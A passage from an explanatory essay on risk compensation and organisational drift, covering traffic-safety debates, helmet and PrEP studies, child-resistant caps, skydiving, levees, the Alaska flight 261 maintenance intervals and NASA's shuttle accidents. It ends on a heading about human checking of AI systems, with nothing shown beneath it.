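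Wilde could answer that H includes the hours people spend walking and cycling in traffic, which probably grew less than the hours they spent in cars. He could also say that A covers all accident losses, including damage and minor injuries, and that deaths may have fallen faster than the other losses. Both answers may be partly right. If so, deaths per head test the theory no better than deaths per kilometre, because neither measures the quantity that should stay constant under the theory.

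Deaths per head can also stay fairly level without any target level of risk. In Smeed's 1949 formula, fitted to data from different countries, deaths per vehicle fall as vehicles per person increase. Under this formula, a country with eight times as many vehicles per person has a quarter as many deaths per vehicle, and so twice as many deaths per head. A country could learn to build better roads, train drivers and treat the injured while its traffic increased, and the two trends could partly cancel out by coincidence.

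In recent decades, German road deaths per head have fallen and have not returned to their former level. Aumovio (2026), a supplier of car technology, cites official figures of 8,400 road deaths in 1985, 5,361 in 2005 and 2,814 in 2025. Deaths therefore fell by two thirds in forty years, while traffic increased and the population did not shrink by anything like as much. Aumovio credits safety systems such as the ones it sells, but the totals don't show how much of the fall these systems caused. Stricter enforcement, better emergency care and changed attitudes to drinking and driving may also have contributed.

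The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between countries. Vertlib and colleagues report that Israel had 38.5 road deaths per million people in 2021, fewer than the European Union average of 44.6. But Israel's death rate per billion vehicle-kilometres, averaged over three years, was slightly higher, at 5.44 against 5.12.

### Wilde's reply to Evans

In 1986 Evans presented seven sets of traffic data that he thought refuted risk homeostasis. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, rejected all seven. He argued that one was consistent with the theory and another was wrong. He objected that the others did not account for changes in the economy or in exposure, relied on guesswork, were irrelevant, or came from unrepresentative cases. He added that all seven could be interpreted in ways that did not conflict with his theory.

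Wilde accepted that rebutting a refutation does not prove a theory. He wanted researchers to run well-controlled field experiments instead of debating old accident records "ad infinitum". That was reasonable advice, but it also applies to his own evidence, since several theories can explain national death rates per head and the recovery after Sweden's switch. The Munich taxi study comes closest to the experiment he asked for and is his best evidence. But one fleet with one device cannot show that compensation is always complete in the long run for all safety measures, and a few lasting exceptions would be enough to refute that theory.

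Evans thought he had plenty of counterexamples to risk homeostasis. In most of the changes he reviewed, f was not −1, the value at which changes in driver behaviour cancel the whole expected safety gain. Seat-belt laws are the clearest counterexample. Newfoundland's drivers did not start driving more dangerously, and deaths fell after belt laws by close to the amount expected from the belts themselves. Motorcycle brakes are another probable counterexample.

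### How much of the benefit do drivers use up?

Drivers adapt to safety measures, but this usually offsets only part of the expected benefit. Later research on many kinds of measure has generally put the offset below half. An average is of limited use, though, because results differ so much between measures. Drivers offset little or none of the protection from seat belts, while the Munich taxi drivers may have offset the entire reduction in crashes expected from their brakes.

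Measures that give drivers new information can even increase crashes. In Israel, engineers made green traffic lights blink for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers that they were about to change. Hakkert and Mahalel found that crashes increased. Evans suspected that drivers used the warning to try to get through before the red light, and that some then changed their minds and braked in front of the car behind. Klein and colleagues filmed the junctions and concluded that the blinking put drivers under more pressure to decide and gave them more opportunities for error. The extra crashes may therefore be due as much to confusion as to any wish to save time.

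People also differ in how they respond to the same measure. In Israel, Vertlib and colleagues found 11 to 14% more speeding tickets for car models with driver-warning systems, but only where the drivers were prone to other violations.

Evans thought planners could predict the direction of people's response to a safety measure better than its size. To learn how large the offset is, they have to introduce the measure and see what people do, and even then the offset is usually hard to quantify.

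## Outside road traffic, when do people answer protection with more risk?

*Risky business* (Hedlund, 2000) gives four rules of thumb for predicting whether people will respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. They won't if they don't know the measure is there, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no reason to change their behaviour, or if someone else tightly controls what they do.

Hedlund worded each rule as a reason not to compensate. The opposite conditions (noticing the measure, being affected by it, having something to gain and being free to act) are therefore necessary for compensation but may not be sufficient. This means the rules do not support the argument, made by opponents of compulsory cycle helmets, that cyclists will very probably take more risks because cycling meets all four conditions. Only cases where people compensated with one of the conditions missing would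 contradict the rules.

The second rule is the vaguest. Hedlund asked whether cyclists feel safer in a helmet, which is not the same as noticing it. In his example, a logger is always aware of his safety gear because the hard hat is hot and the goggles steam up, but he may not feel any safer for it.

Both sides of the helmet debate have also cited Hedlund's general conclusion as support. He thought the evidence overwhelming that "every safety law or regulation is not counterbalanced by compensating behavior". Supporters of helmets quoted this against risk compensation. Opponents stressed the word "every" and took him to mean that people do compensate for some measures. The opponents' reading fits better with his advice never to assume that behaviour will stay the same.

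The table applies the conditions to the cases in this section. The entries are judgements, and Hedlund might have made some of them differently.

| Protection | Do people notice it? | Do they feel safer? | What could they gain from more risk? | Are they free to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle helmet | Yes | Some do | A few minutes, or a livelier ride | Yes |
| Hockey helmet and pads | Yes | Yes | An advantage over opponents | Within the rules |
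| Medicine that prevents HIV | Yes, except in a blinded trial | Yes | Sex without condoms | Yes, if the partner agrees |
| Child-resistant medicine cap | Yes | Some parents do | Less effort | Yes |
| More reliable parachute | Yes | Yes | A faster, more exciting descent | Mostly |
| Levee | Builders do, later residents may not | Yes | Flat land near a river | If planning rules allow |

### Do cyclists ride faster in helmets?

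In 2009 and 2010, researchers in Bordeaux lent bicycles to 1,798 people and randomly assigned each to receive a free helmet, a brochure promoting helmets, both, or neither. Cameras at five places in the city recorded how fast they rode. *Risk Compensation* (Messiah et al., 2012) reports that men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, while women rode at about the same speed either way. Messiah and colleagues concluded that the men had compensated, but not enough to cancel the helmet's protection.

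The researchers handed out the helmets at random, but the cyclists decided when to wear them and did so in only 3.8% of the recordings. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that nobody had measured the men's speed before the trial. Perhaps the men who already rode fast were the ones who chose to wear helmets. Or the same man may have ridden slowly to work without a helmet and worn one for a long ride at the weekend. Comparing all the men who were offered a helmet with all the others would have avoided both problems. But so few men wore helmets that the two averages would have differed by perhaps 0.2 km/h, even if a helmet made its wearer 2.4 km/h faster.

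Radun and colleagues found 20 publications that cited the trial, 15 of which used it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics had made the same mistake in an earlier report in Finnish.

For a 2011 paper also called *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had 35 people ride down a hill once with a helmet and once without. Without their helmets, regular wearers rode more slowly and felt more at risk. People who did not normally wear one, the group a helmet law would affect, rode at the same speed either way.

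These non-wearers might have sped up once they were used to a helmet. In 2015 a follow-up experiment in Norway gave about 40 of them up to two hours of practice between test rides. Afterwards their speeds with and without a helmet differed by about 0.3 km/h, which could easily be chance. But two hours may be too short for a habit to form.

Of the 23 studies reviewed in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019), 18 did not support risk compensation, three gave mixed results and two supported it. Ten of the studies found that helmet users cycled more safely than other people. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and cautious people may be more likely to buy helmets, which could hide some compensation. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of studies that pool injury data, concludes that the fall in deaths and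 serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour. It does not establish whether that change helps or harms.

Opponents reply that compensation could be too small to see. British cyclists had about one death per 25 million kilometres, so one extra fatal mistake in many millions of kilometres could cancel the benefit, and filming would not detect it. This is a fair criticism of studies that film cyclists, but it also means that such studies cannot support the opponents' claim.

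Making helmets compulsory can also change how much people cycle. Opponents of helmet laws say that cycling in Australia fell by about twice as much as hospital admissions for cyclists' head injuries. If cycling fell by 30% and head injuries by 15%, head injuries per kilometre would rise by about a fifth. Such a rise could mean that cyclists took more risks, or that the most careful ones gave up cycling. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* adds that a fall in cycling after a helmet law may not last.

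### Can people respond to protection they are not thinking about?

One experiment appears to break Hedlund's first rule. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted 80 adults with an eye tracker, mounted on a cycle helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. Nobody described the helmet as protection. The participants then played a computer game in which they inflated a balloon and tried to stop before it burst. Those wearing helmets took more risk, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the game.

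Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind without people realising it. If so, protection can change people's behaviour without their noticing, and may even lead them to take risks that it does nothing to reduce. But bursting a balloon carried no risk of injury, and Gamble and Walker left open whether the effect would appear in real settings.

Drivers may also respond to a cyclist's helmet. In 2007 Ian Walker reported on about 2,500 vehicles that had overtaken him on his bicycle in England. Drivers left 8.5 cm less room when he wore a helmet, out of an average gap of 1.2 to 1.3 metres. Jake Olivier and a colleague re-analysed the data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* and found that helmets made no clear difference to how often drivers came within a metre. Walker analysed the data again and disagreed.

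They disagree about which gaps are dangerous. If a driver endangers a cyclist only by coming within a metre, Olivier's test, which sorts drivers into "close" and "not close", is the right one, and a gap that shrinks from 1.30 to 1.21 metres hardly matters. If the danger grows steadily as the gap narrows, the test discards information and could miss a real effect. Either way, the data come from one cyclist, who knew when he was wearing the helmet.

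Under Hedlund's second rule, drivers have no reason to come closer to someone wearing a helmet, because the helmet does not protect the drivers. A face mask, however, also protects people near the wearer. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people moved closer to someone in a mask, but described the compensation as "at best partial".

### Skiers and hockey players

In a 2003 survey of 1,779 adult skiers and snowboarders at 34 resorts in the western United States and Canada, helmet wearers reported going more slowly and challenging themselves less than those without helmets. However, some studies have found that skiers in helmets go faster on average. People may overstate their caution in a survey, but the speeds are also hard to interpret, because good skiers go faster and may be more likely to own a helmet.

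One large study of injury records, which don't rely on skiers' own accounts of their behavior, found no evidence that helmets led to more severe injuries or more violent crashes. A systematic review of 16 studies also found no sign that skiers took more risks because they wore helmets. Deaths have not fallen as more skiers have worn helmets, perhaps because helmets are better at preventing minor head injuries than at saving someone who hits a tree at speed.

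A hard tackle can win a match, so players of contact sports have more to gain from taking risks than a cyclist who saves a minute or two by speeding up on the way to work. Hedlund observed that some ice hockey and American football players responded to compulsory protective equipment by playing more violently within the rules, which sometimes led to stricter rules.

Helmets may still have benefited hockey players overall. One study compared professionals who entered the draft in the ten seasons before helmets became compulsory with those who entered in the ten seasons after. The later group's careers lasted about two years longer. Pay, medical care and the number of teams could also have affected how long players stayed, so helmets may explain only part of the difference.

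### HIV prevention in trials and in ordinary use

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. In a blinded trial, participants do not know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, so Hedlund's first condition is not met. The trial can measure how well the drug works, but not how people behave once they know they are protected.

Researchers in the English PROUD trial randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start PrEP either at once or after a year, and the men knew which group they were in. Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, an 86% lower infection rate. Other sexually transmitted infections, which are a more reliable sign of sex without condoms than self-reports, were about equally common in both groups. But the men had joined because they were already at high risk, so many of them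 may have had few precautions left to drop.

Behaviour seems to have changed more in ordinary use. Researchers in Victoria, Australia, followed 1,378 men before and after they joined a large PrEP programme. Diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections rose 41%, from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 people per year. PrEP users are also tested often, which picks up infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. When the researchers adjusted for the extra testing, the rise was 12%. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

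Even so, HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men in New South Wales fell by about a quarter after a similar programme had enrolled 3,700 men. Only two of those men became infected during the study. Other changes, such as earlier treatment of people with HIV, could have contributed to the fall across the state.

Circumcision partly protects men from catching HIV from women. In a South African trial of 3,274 men, those randomly assigned to early circumcision became slightly more sexually active than the others but had 60% fewer new infections. Trial staff also gave the men safer-sex counselling, which men outside a trial might not get. Across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, circumcised men were no more likely than others to skip condoms or have several partners. But many of them may have been circumcised as babies, so these studies provide little evidence of how men behave after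 gaining protection as adults.

*Give PrEP a chance* objects that researchers often confuse risk compensation with disinhibition, the loss of self-restraint that makes some drunk people stop caring about danger. A PrEP user who is compensating should go back to condoms after missing several pills, because the protection has weakened, while one who had lost all restraint would not. Some users may take PrEP so that they can have sex without condoms, which raises their chance of getting infections that PrEP does not prevent.

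### Did child-resistant caps make parents careless?

Parents may respond to safety measures by allowing their children to take more risk. In one laboratory study, mothers shown materials with safety precautions tolerated riskier behaviour by their children than mothers shown the same materials without the precautions. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that child-resistant caps had a "lulling effect" of this kind. After the United States required the caps on aspirin, he found no fall in aspirin poisonings that he could attribute to the caps, and poisonings from some painkillers without them increased. Wilde claimed that accidental poisonings had become more frequent because parents handled and stored the safer bottles less carefully.

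Supporters of child-resistant caps point to fewer deaths. By one American estimate, the caps saved more than 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription medicines. In Canada, deaths from poisoning among people under 20 fell by 47% in the 35 years after 1962. But Canadian deaths from other kinds of injury fell by roughly as much, so the caps may explain little of the decline. The American estimate depends on a forecast of how many children would have died without the caps, and from the 1980s parents gave their children less aspirin because doctors had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

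Both sides may be partly right, since they count different things. More children could swallow a few tablets while fewer swallow a fatal dose. Judging by the evidence on deaths, the caps probably did more good than harm, but nobody has a firm figure for how much of the benefit was lost to riskier behavior.

An open bottle is also ambiguous evidence of compensation. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* lists leaving hard-to-open caps off as one way people become less vigilant, but a parent may do this just because the cap is a nuisance. That fits Rasmussen's pressure to save effort and does not require the parent to feel safe. Parents are compensating if they close the bottle but leave it within a child's reach because they trust the cap.

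### Skydivers and faster canopies

According to a rule attributed to the skydiving pioneer Bill Booth, skydivers take more chances as their equipment gets safer, which keeps the death rate constant. Parachutes became much more reliable, and many skydivers began to carry a device that automatically opens the reserve parachute if they are still falling too fast near the ground. But for a long time the number of deaths stayed roughly proportional to the number of participants, which seemed to support Booth's rule. Skydivers had started using smaller canopies that fly much faster, and more of them died while landing, after high-speed manoeuvres close to the ground.

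All four of Hedlund's conditions hold for skydiving, and the extra risk is part of the attraction. Skydiving is the closest case in this section to a 100% offset. But there is no comparison group of skydivers who kept the old equipment, and fast canopies might have become popular anyway. The pattern also did not last, at least in the United States. The United States Parachute Association recorded more than 40 deaths a year in the 1970s and 10 in 2023, from about 3.65 million jumps.

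### Levees that attract building

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It makes small floods rarer, so people build houses there. When a flood does overtop or break the levee, it can do more damage than it would have before the levee was built.

Suppose a flood plain has 100 homes, and every flood does £50,000 of damage to each. A levee reduces flooding from once every ten years to once every hundred.

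| Situation | Damage per flood | Average damage a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 homes, no levee | £5 million | £500,000 | – |
| 100 homes, levee | £5 million | £50,000 | 0% |
| 500 homes, levee | £25 million | £250,000 | 44% |
| 1,500 homes, levee | £75 million | £750,000 | 156% |

Even in the last row, each household is one-tenth as likely to be flooded as before. The total damage grows because there are more homes, and the calculation leaves out the value of having somewhere to live. It also assumes that later residents suffer no more damage than earlier ones, though people who have never seen a flood may be less prepared for one.

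Towns may put levees where they already expect to grow, so new construction after a levee goes up does not prove that the levee caused it. To measure the levee's effect, researchers would have to compare the protected land with similar flood plains that stayed unprotected.

Levees also show a gap in Hedlund's rules, which describe a single person who notices the protection, gains from extra risk and bears the danger. A developer can notice the levee and profit from the houses, while a family that moves in twenty years later bears the danger and may never think about the river. Like the ferry company that paid only a tenth of its accident losses, the developer has little reason to limit the risk.

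### How much more risk would cancel the benefit?

Hedlund's third condition, that people have something to gain by taking more risk, best explains the differences between these cases. Skydivers, hockey players and developers do gain something they want, and all three groups seem to have offset protection by taking more risk. Cyclists on an ordinary trip gain little, and most studies of them find no compensation. But almost any behaviour has some benefit, so the condition can be applied too loosely. Researchers have to judge the size of the benefit before they test for compensation, as they do with the causes of Wilde's target level.

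Even a strong motive to take more risk may also produce only a small offset, because some measures are so effective that a modest change in behaviour cannot cancel them. If a measure removes a share e of the risk, people must multiply the risk they take by 1/(1 − e) to return to their original level of risk.

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Increase needed to cancel it | Change that researchers observed |
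|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle helmet | about 75% of head injuries, by supporters' estimates | 4 times | Men up to 14% faster, perhaps for other reasons |
| Circumcision | 60% | 2.5 times | Slightly more sexual activity |
| PrEP | 86% | about 7 times | 12% more diagnoses of other infections |

The last column is only a rough guide to risk. For example, a cyclist who rides 14% faster has about 30% more kinetic energy, and rates of different sexually transmitted infections do not all change together. But the changes are so far below the break-even level that better measurement is unlikely to raise them to it.

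People can cancel the benefit of a weaker measure with a much smaller increase in risk. Engineers expected anti-lock brakes to prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes, but drivers would cancel that whole benefit by taking only 11 to 18% more risk.

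## Do industrial accidents show organisations using up their margins?

Rasmussen's own cases of migration, such as the Zeebrugge capsize, show organisations close to the safety boundary on the day of the accident, but they include few measurements of how the organisations got there. The record is better for the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, because airlines schedule much of their maintenance by the number of flight hours between tasks.

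On 31 January 2000 the airline's MD-83, flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco, dived into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to a worn nut in the tail. A long screw, called the jackscrew, turns inside this nut to tilt the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer is the small rear wing that helps to point the aircraft up or down. The nut is softer than the screw, so it slowly wears. When the last of its thread sheared off, the pilots lost control, because no other part of the aircraft did the same job.

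Mechanics protected the nut by regularly greasing the screw to slow the wear and, at longer intervals, measuring the play between screw and nut to see how much thread had worn away. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) lists every change the airline made to the intervals for both tasks.

| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
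|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

Some of these changes happened without a decision about the jackscrew. From 1988 mechanics greased it at every eighth "A check", a routine inspection. When the airline lengthened the time between A checks from 125 hours to 150 and then to 200, the time between greasings grew from 1,000 hours to 1,200 and then 1,600. Investigators could not determine what reasons, if any, the airline had given for the changes of 1988, 1991 and 1994.

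In 1996 the airline moved the greasing to a separate schedule, once every eight months. An inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted this because the manufacturer now recommended greasing only every 3,600 hours or 15 months. That year the airline also asked to extend the interval between its large "C checks" from 13 months to 15, and gave the FAA the maintenance records of five aircraft. The airline's review of those records identified two lubrication jobs that should not be done less often, neither of them on the jackscrew. The FAA approved the request about a month later. Mechanics measured jackscrew wear at every second C check, so the approval also lengthened the time between wear checks, and nobody had considered that change separately.

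The margin also shrank because the aircraft flew more. Between 1988 and 1996 the interval between wear checks rose from 26 months to 30, which came to about 9,550 flight hours. At the 1988 rate of flying, 30 months would have been about 7,400 hours, close to the 7,200 that the manufacturer recommended. Alaska was the only US airline at the time that set these intervals in months without a limit on flight hours.

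### Why the longer intervals looked safe

The airline relied on the manufacturer's new recommendation, which was based on reliability data from the airlines. Much of that data probably came from aircraft whose mechanics had greased the jackscrew far more often than every 3,600 hours. The group that revised the recommendation did not consider the earlier interval of 600 to 900 hours, and nobody consulted the manufacturer's design engineers. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, objects that the airline and the regulator had apparently treated the lack of recorded problems with the jackscrew as a sufficient reason to check it less often.

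Average wear rates showed no sign of danger either. In 1991 the manufacturer surveyed airlines that flew the MD-80 family and its predecessor, the DC-9. The DC-9 operators greased the screw every 1,329 hours on average and reported 0.0011 inches of wear per 1,000 hours. The MD-80 operators greased it every 804 hours on average and reported 0.0013 inches. Longer intervals therefore did not seem to cause faster wear, although a few badly greased screws can go unnoticed in an average. A year earlier, one airline had reported a nut wearing about five times as fast as the average.

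In September 1997 mechanics measured 0.040 inches of play in the nut on the aircraft that later crashed. This was the permitted limit, and they planned to replace the nut. Three days later other mechanics measured 0.033 inches five times, and the aircraft went back into service. At the average MD-80 wear rate, the play would have grown by about 0.012 inches over the 9,550 hours before the next check. That would have put the nut slightly over the limit, with most of its thread left. But the nut failed after about 9,000 hours, before the check due in March 2000.

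The NTSB concluded that mechanics had missed or botched the last greasing and at least one before it. The mechanic responsible for the last one thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated about four and a half. A proper greasing seems to have lasted the full eight months, since most of the airline's MD-80s did not wear excessively. But the longer interval used up the airline's allowance for mistakes. Missing one greasing left the screw without fresh grease for 5,100 hours, because greasings were 2,550 hours apart. At the 500-hour interval of 1987, mechanics would have had to miss nine in a row to leave it for 5,000 hours. The wear check should have caught the damage, but the airline had weakened that safeguard too by lengthening the interval between checks.

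Much depended on the quality of the work. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) describes inspections that airlines carried out after the crash. Alaska found reportable problems on six of its 34 MD-80s. US Airways, which also greased its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, found none on 62. At Alaska's rate, it would have found about 11. Both airlines had the same small allowance for missed greasings, but apparently only Alaska's mechanics missed enough to exceed it.

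### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA and the booster's manufacturer already knew that hot gas eroded the rings, because they had found the damage on earlier flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that competent engineers kept approving launches because the warnings seemed much less clear at the time than they did afterwards. Some were mixed, because a flight with damaged rings might be followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Others were weak, because the damage had occurred in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Later the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign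 that the booster was working as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one repair, a heat-resistant putty that seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation come to regard as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from its standards. Engineers judged each new case of erosion against the level they had accepted last time, so the standard could shift a long way without anyone proposing a large change. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings, which made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion.

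Officials claimed that the rings had a safety factor of three, because they had lost no more than a third of their radius on the earlier flights and experiments suggested that they would fail only after losing all of it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. The designers had not expected any erosion, so finding it meant that they did not understand how the joint behaved. Erosion that reached a third of the radius on one flight might go much deeper on the next.

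Vaughan notes that, despite pressure to launch on time, NASA always stopped flights to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But it did not stop them for a thorough study of problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Managers did not hide the erosion from their superiors. Everyone at the agency knew about it, but the people who reviewed each launch depended on analysis from the project engineers, who had already judged that it was safe to fly.

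This account supports part of Rasmussen's theory. Under pressure from budgets and schedules, NASA came to accept more damage over time. But its engineers had not wanted the ring erosion or sought it as a way to save money or effort. The pressure worked mainly by making it harder to stop and investigate.

### What does a run of successes prove?

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued in 1988 that success encourages organisations to trim their margins, a process they called fine-tuning. In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker attributes this to uneven feedback. An airline that greases a jackscrew less often can see at once how much time and money it has saved, but not how much safety it has lost. Each uneventful flight then seems to confirm that the old interval was wasteful. These flights are weak evidence, because even the imaginary plant that had lost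 two of its three barriers would probably go a year without an accident.

The shuttle had flown only 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, all without a disaster. Even if each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen about 38% of the time. The O-ring erosion was better evidence of the danger than the safe landings were, because engineers could measure it after each flight.

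NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and managers had come to accept it. The official investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. They also found that NASA had never given its new safety office the authority that the *Challenger* commission recommended, and that other improvements had been undone over time. The repetition makes it less likely that *Challenger* was a freak event. But Vaughan worked on the staff of the second investigation, which compared its findings with her earlier work, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

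### Could any accident be told as drift?

Dekker uses flight 261 as an example of "drift into failure", a slow movement toward the edge of safe operation through many small decisions that each looked sensible at the time. Scott Snook proposed a related idea, "practical drift", after studying how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Princeton University Press describes it as a slow, steady separation of practice from written procedure. Cost matters less in Snook's account than in Rasmussen's. According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, Snook was interested in people who adapt general rules to local tasks without telling anyone outside their group, so that groups gradually stop working by the same rules.

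Leveson, Allen and Storey used a different theory to explain the same shootdown in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. They attributed it to a lack of adequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. Both explanations can be true, but the shootdown cannot show which is better because it fits both.

Drift is particularly easy to find after an accident, because supporters of the theory can count any earlier change in the company's methods as part of it. If the company changed nothing, they can say that the boundary moved, for example because the equipment aged. If a company cuts its margin and has no accident, they can say that it may not have reached the boundary yet. Unless researchers measure the distance to the boundary, no outcome would count against the theory.

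Hindsight also affects which steps an account includes. Dekker describes the greasing interval as growing without interruption, and gives it as 1,000 hours in 1987. According to the NTSB report, the airline shortened it that year from 700 hours to 500, because mechanics began to grease the screw at every "B check" instead of every other one. Dekker leaves out this change, the only one toward safety. He also starts from the 300 hours in the original design documents, which makes the final interval more than eight times as long, but it was less than four times as long as the airline's own interval in 1985. The margin shrank a great deal by either measure.

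Dekker stresses that the longer intervals broke no rules, and the FAA did approve or accept the changes of 1996. But other parts of the case look more like ordinary bad management, which makes the airline a poor example of normal people doing normal work. It switched to a different grease without the internal signatures its procedures required, though the NTSB did not think the new grease had contributed to the crash. It measured wear with a home-made tool that did not meet the manufacturer's specifications. FAA inspectors found after the crash that staff were not following company procedures and that three required senior posts were vacant.

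The choice of cases is also a problem. Suppose nine out of ten companies that had a serious accident had cut their margins in the years before. We would learn little from this if nine out of ten companies without an accident had done the same. Investigators spent almost three years on flight 261, but airlines whose jackscrews did not fail get no such inquiry. US Airways provides one comparison, and its long interval alone did not lead to worn nuts.

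Supporters can fairly reply that the migration theory does not predict an accident at every company that cuts its margin. Rasmussen expected normal variation to determine which companies cross the boundary. US Airways may have moved as close to the boundary as Alaska did and had better mechanics or better luck. This reply is consistent with the theory, but it means that accidents alone cannot test the theory, so researchers have to observe whether companies move toward the boundary.

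### Why did airlines become safer?

Airlines have competed hard on price for decades, and flying has become much safer in that time. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell almost fortyfold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. This could not have happened if cost pressure always pushed organisations back to the boundary and accidents there were as common as before.

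A defender of migration has two good answers. Better engines, navigation and training may have moved the boundary outwards faster than airlines moved toward it, leaving part of the added margin unused. Aviation also has strong counter-gradients, which push airlines back from the boundary. After flight 261 crashed, the FAA made the whole industry restore a margin that Alaska Airlines had used up over more than a decade. Ten weeks after the crash, Alaska was greasing its jackscrews every 650 hours under new FAA orders, which also required every US airline to check the wear at least every 2,000 hours.

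Both answers defend the theory by weakening it to the claim that migration is a tendency other forces can outweigh. To be useful, the theory would then have to predict when they will. Dekker's version is easier to reconcile with the record because he calls drift the greatest *remaining* risk in systems that are already very safe. Drift could then explain a large share of a small and shrinking number of accidents.

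A similar objection comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These organisations did dangerous work at high speed and had few serious accidents. The researchers described staff who looked constantly for small signs of trouble, kept backups for important tasks and let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

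If such habits can preserve a margin for decades, migration is not inevitable. But this research has the opposite selection problem because it starts with organisations that had done well, and an organisation can look reliable until it fails. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA had 24 successful shuttle flights and a formal launch review in which engineers were expected to challenge one another's analysis. Vaughan found that the review still approved the flights with eroded O-rings.

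Few studies follow many organisations over time, including those without accidents. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley analysed records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning. This finding agrees with Vaughan's account of weak and routine signals and does not depend on a single disaster. It shows that airlines missed chances to learn, but not that they were moving toward the safety boundary.

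Dekker doubts that counting incidents can reveal drift in very safe systems, because he thinks accidents there grow out of normal work that nobody would report. His own example gives some reason to think reports can help. Airlines had reported unusually worn jackscrews in the 1960s, in 1984 and in 1990, and the manufacturer had twice responded by reminding them to grease the screw every 600 hours. Alaska Airlines received the second reminder in 1991, when its greasing interval was already twice that long.

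### Telling migration from ordinary variation

Working methods change all the time, so a few changes toward danger prove little. Alaska changed its two intervals seven times before the crash, counting each interval separately, and lengthened them six times. If lengthening and shortening had been equally likely, six or more lengthenings in seven changes would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Even this figure overstates the evidence, since some of the changes were related and the airline is famous only because its aircraft crashed.

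Weaker tendencies are much harder to detect. The imaginary ferry crew that shortened its checks 55% of the time lost a third of them over 200 departures. A researcher who counted only the direction of each change would need almost 800 changes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this crew from one with no tendency. Measuring the length of the checks at the beginning and the end would be quicker, but random changes also add up, so the researcher would need to measure many crews.

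A steady decline in protection could also be sensible. Engineers who design a new aircraft have no service records, so they may ask for more maintenance than it needs. An airline that later reduces the work in the light of good evidence is correcting the first guess. To separate this from migration, researchers would need to look at what happens to the equipment and at when the cuts occur:

- If the airline is removing unnecessary work, wear and near misses should stay about the same. If it is migrating, they should become more common, even while accidents remain too rare to count.
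- Migration should speed up when money or staff are short and slow down when a regulator or a safety campaign pushes back. Cuts based on evidence should follow new data.
- After an accident, organisations that migrate should restore their margins and then begin to lose them again. NASA did this between 1986 and 2003, although Vaughan attributes part of the decline to budget decisions by the White House and Congress.

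Researchers would have to choose the measure of margin beforehand and apply it to companies with and without accidents. Jackscrews would have suited such a study unusually well, because mechanics at every airline already measured the play in the nut. The measurements were rough, as the two readings of September 1997 show, but averages over hundreds of aircraft could have revealed a trend. But until the summer after the crash, mechanics did not have to record readings within the limit.

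## Do people check AI systems less as the systems become more reliable?

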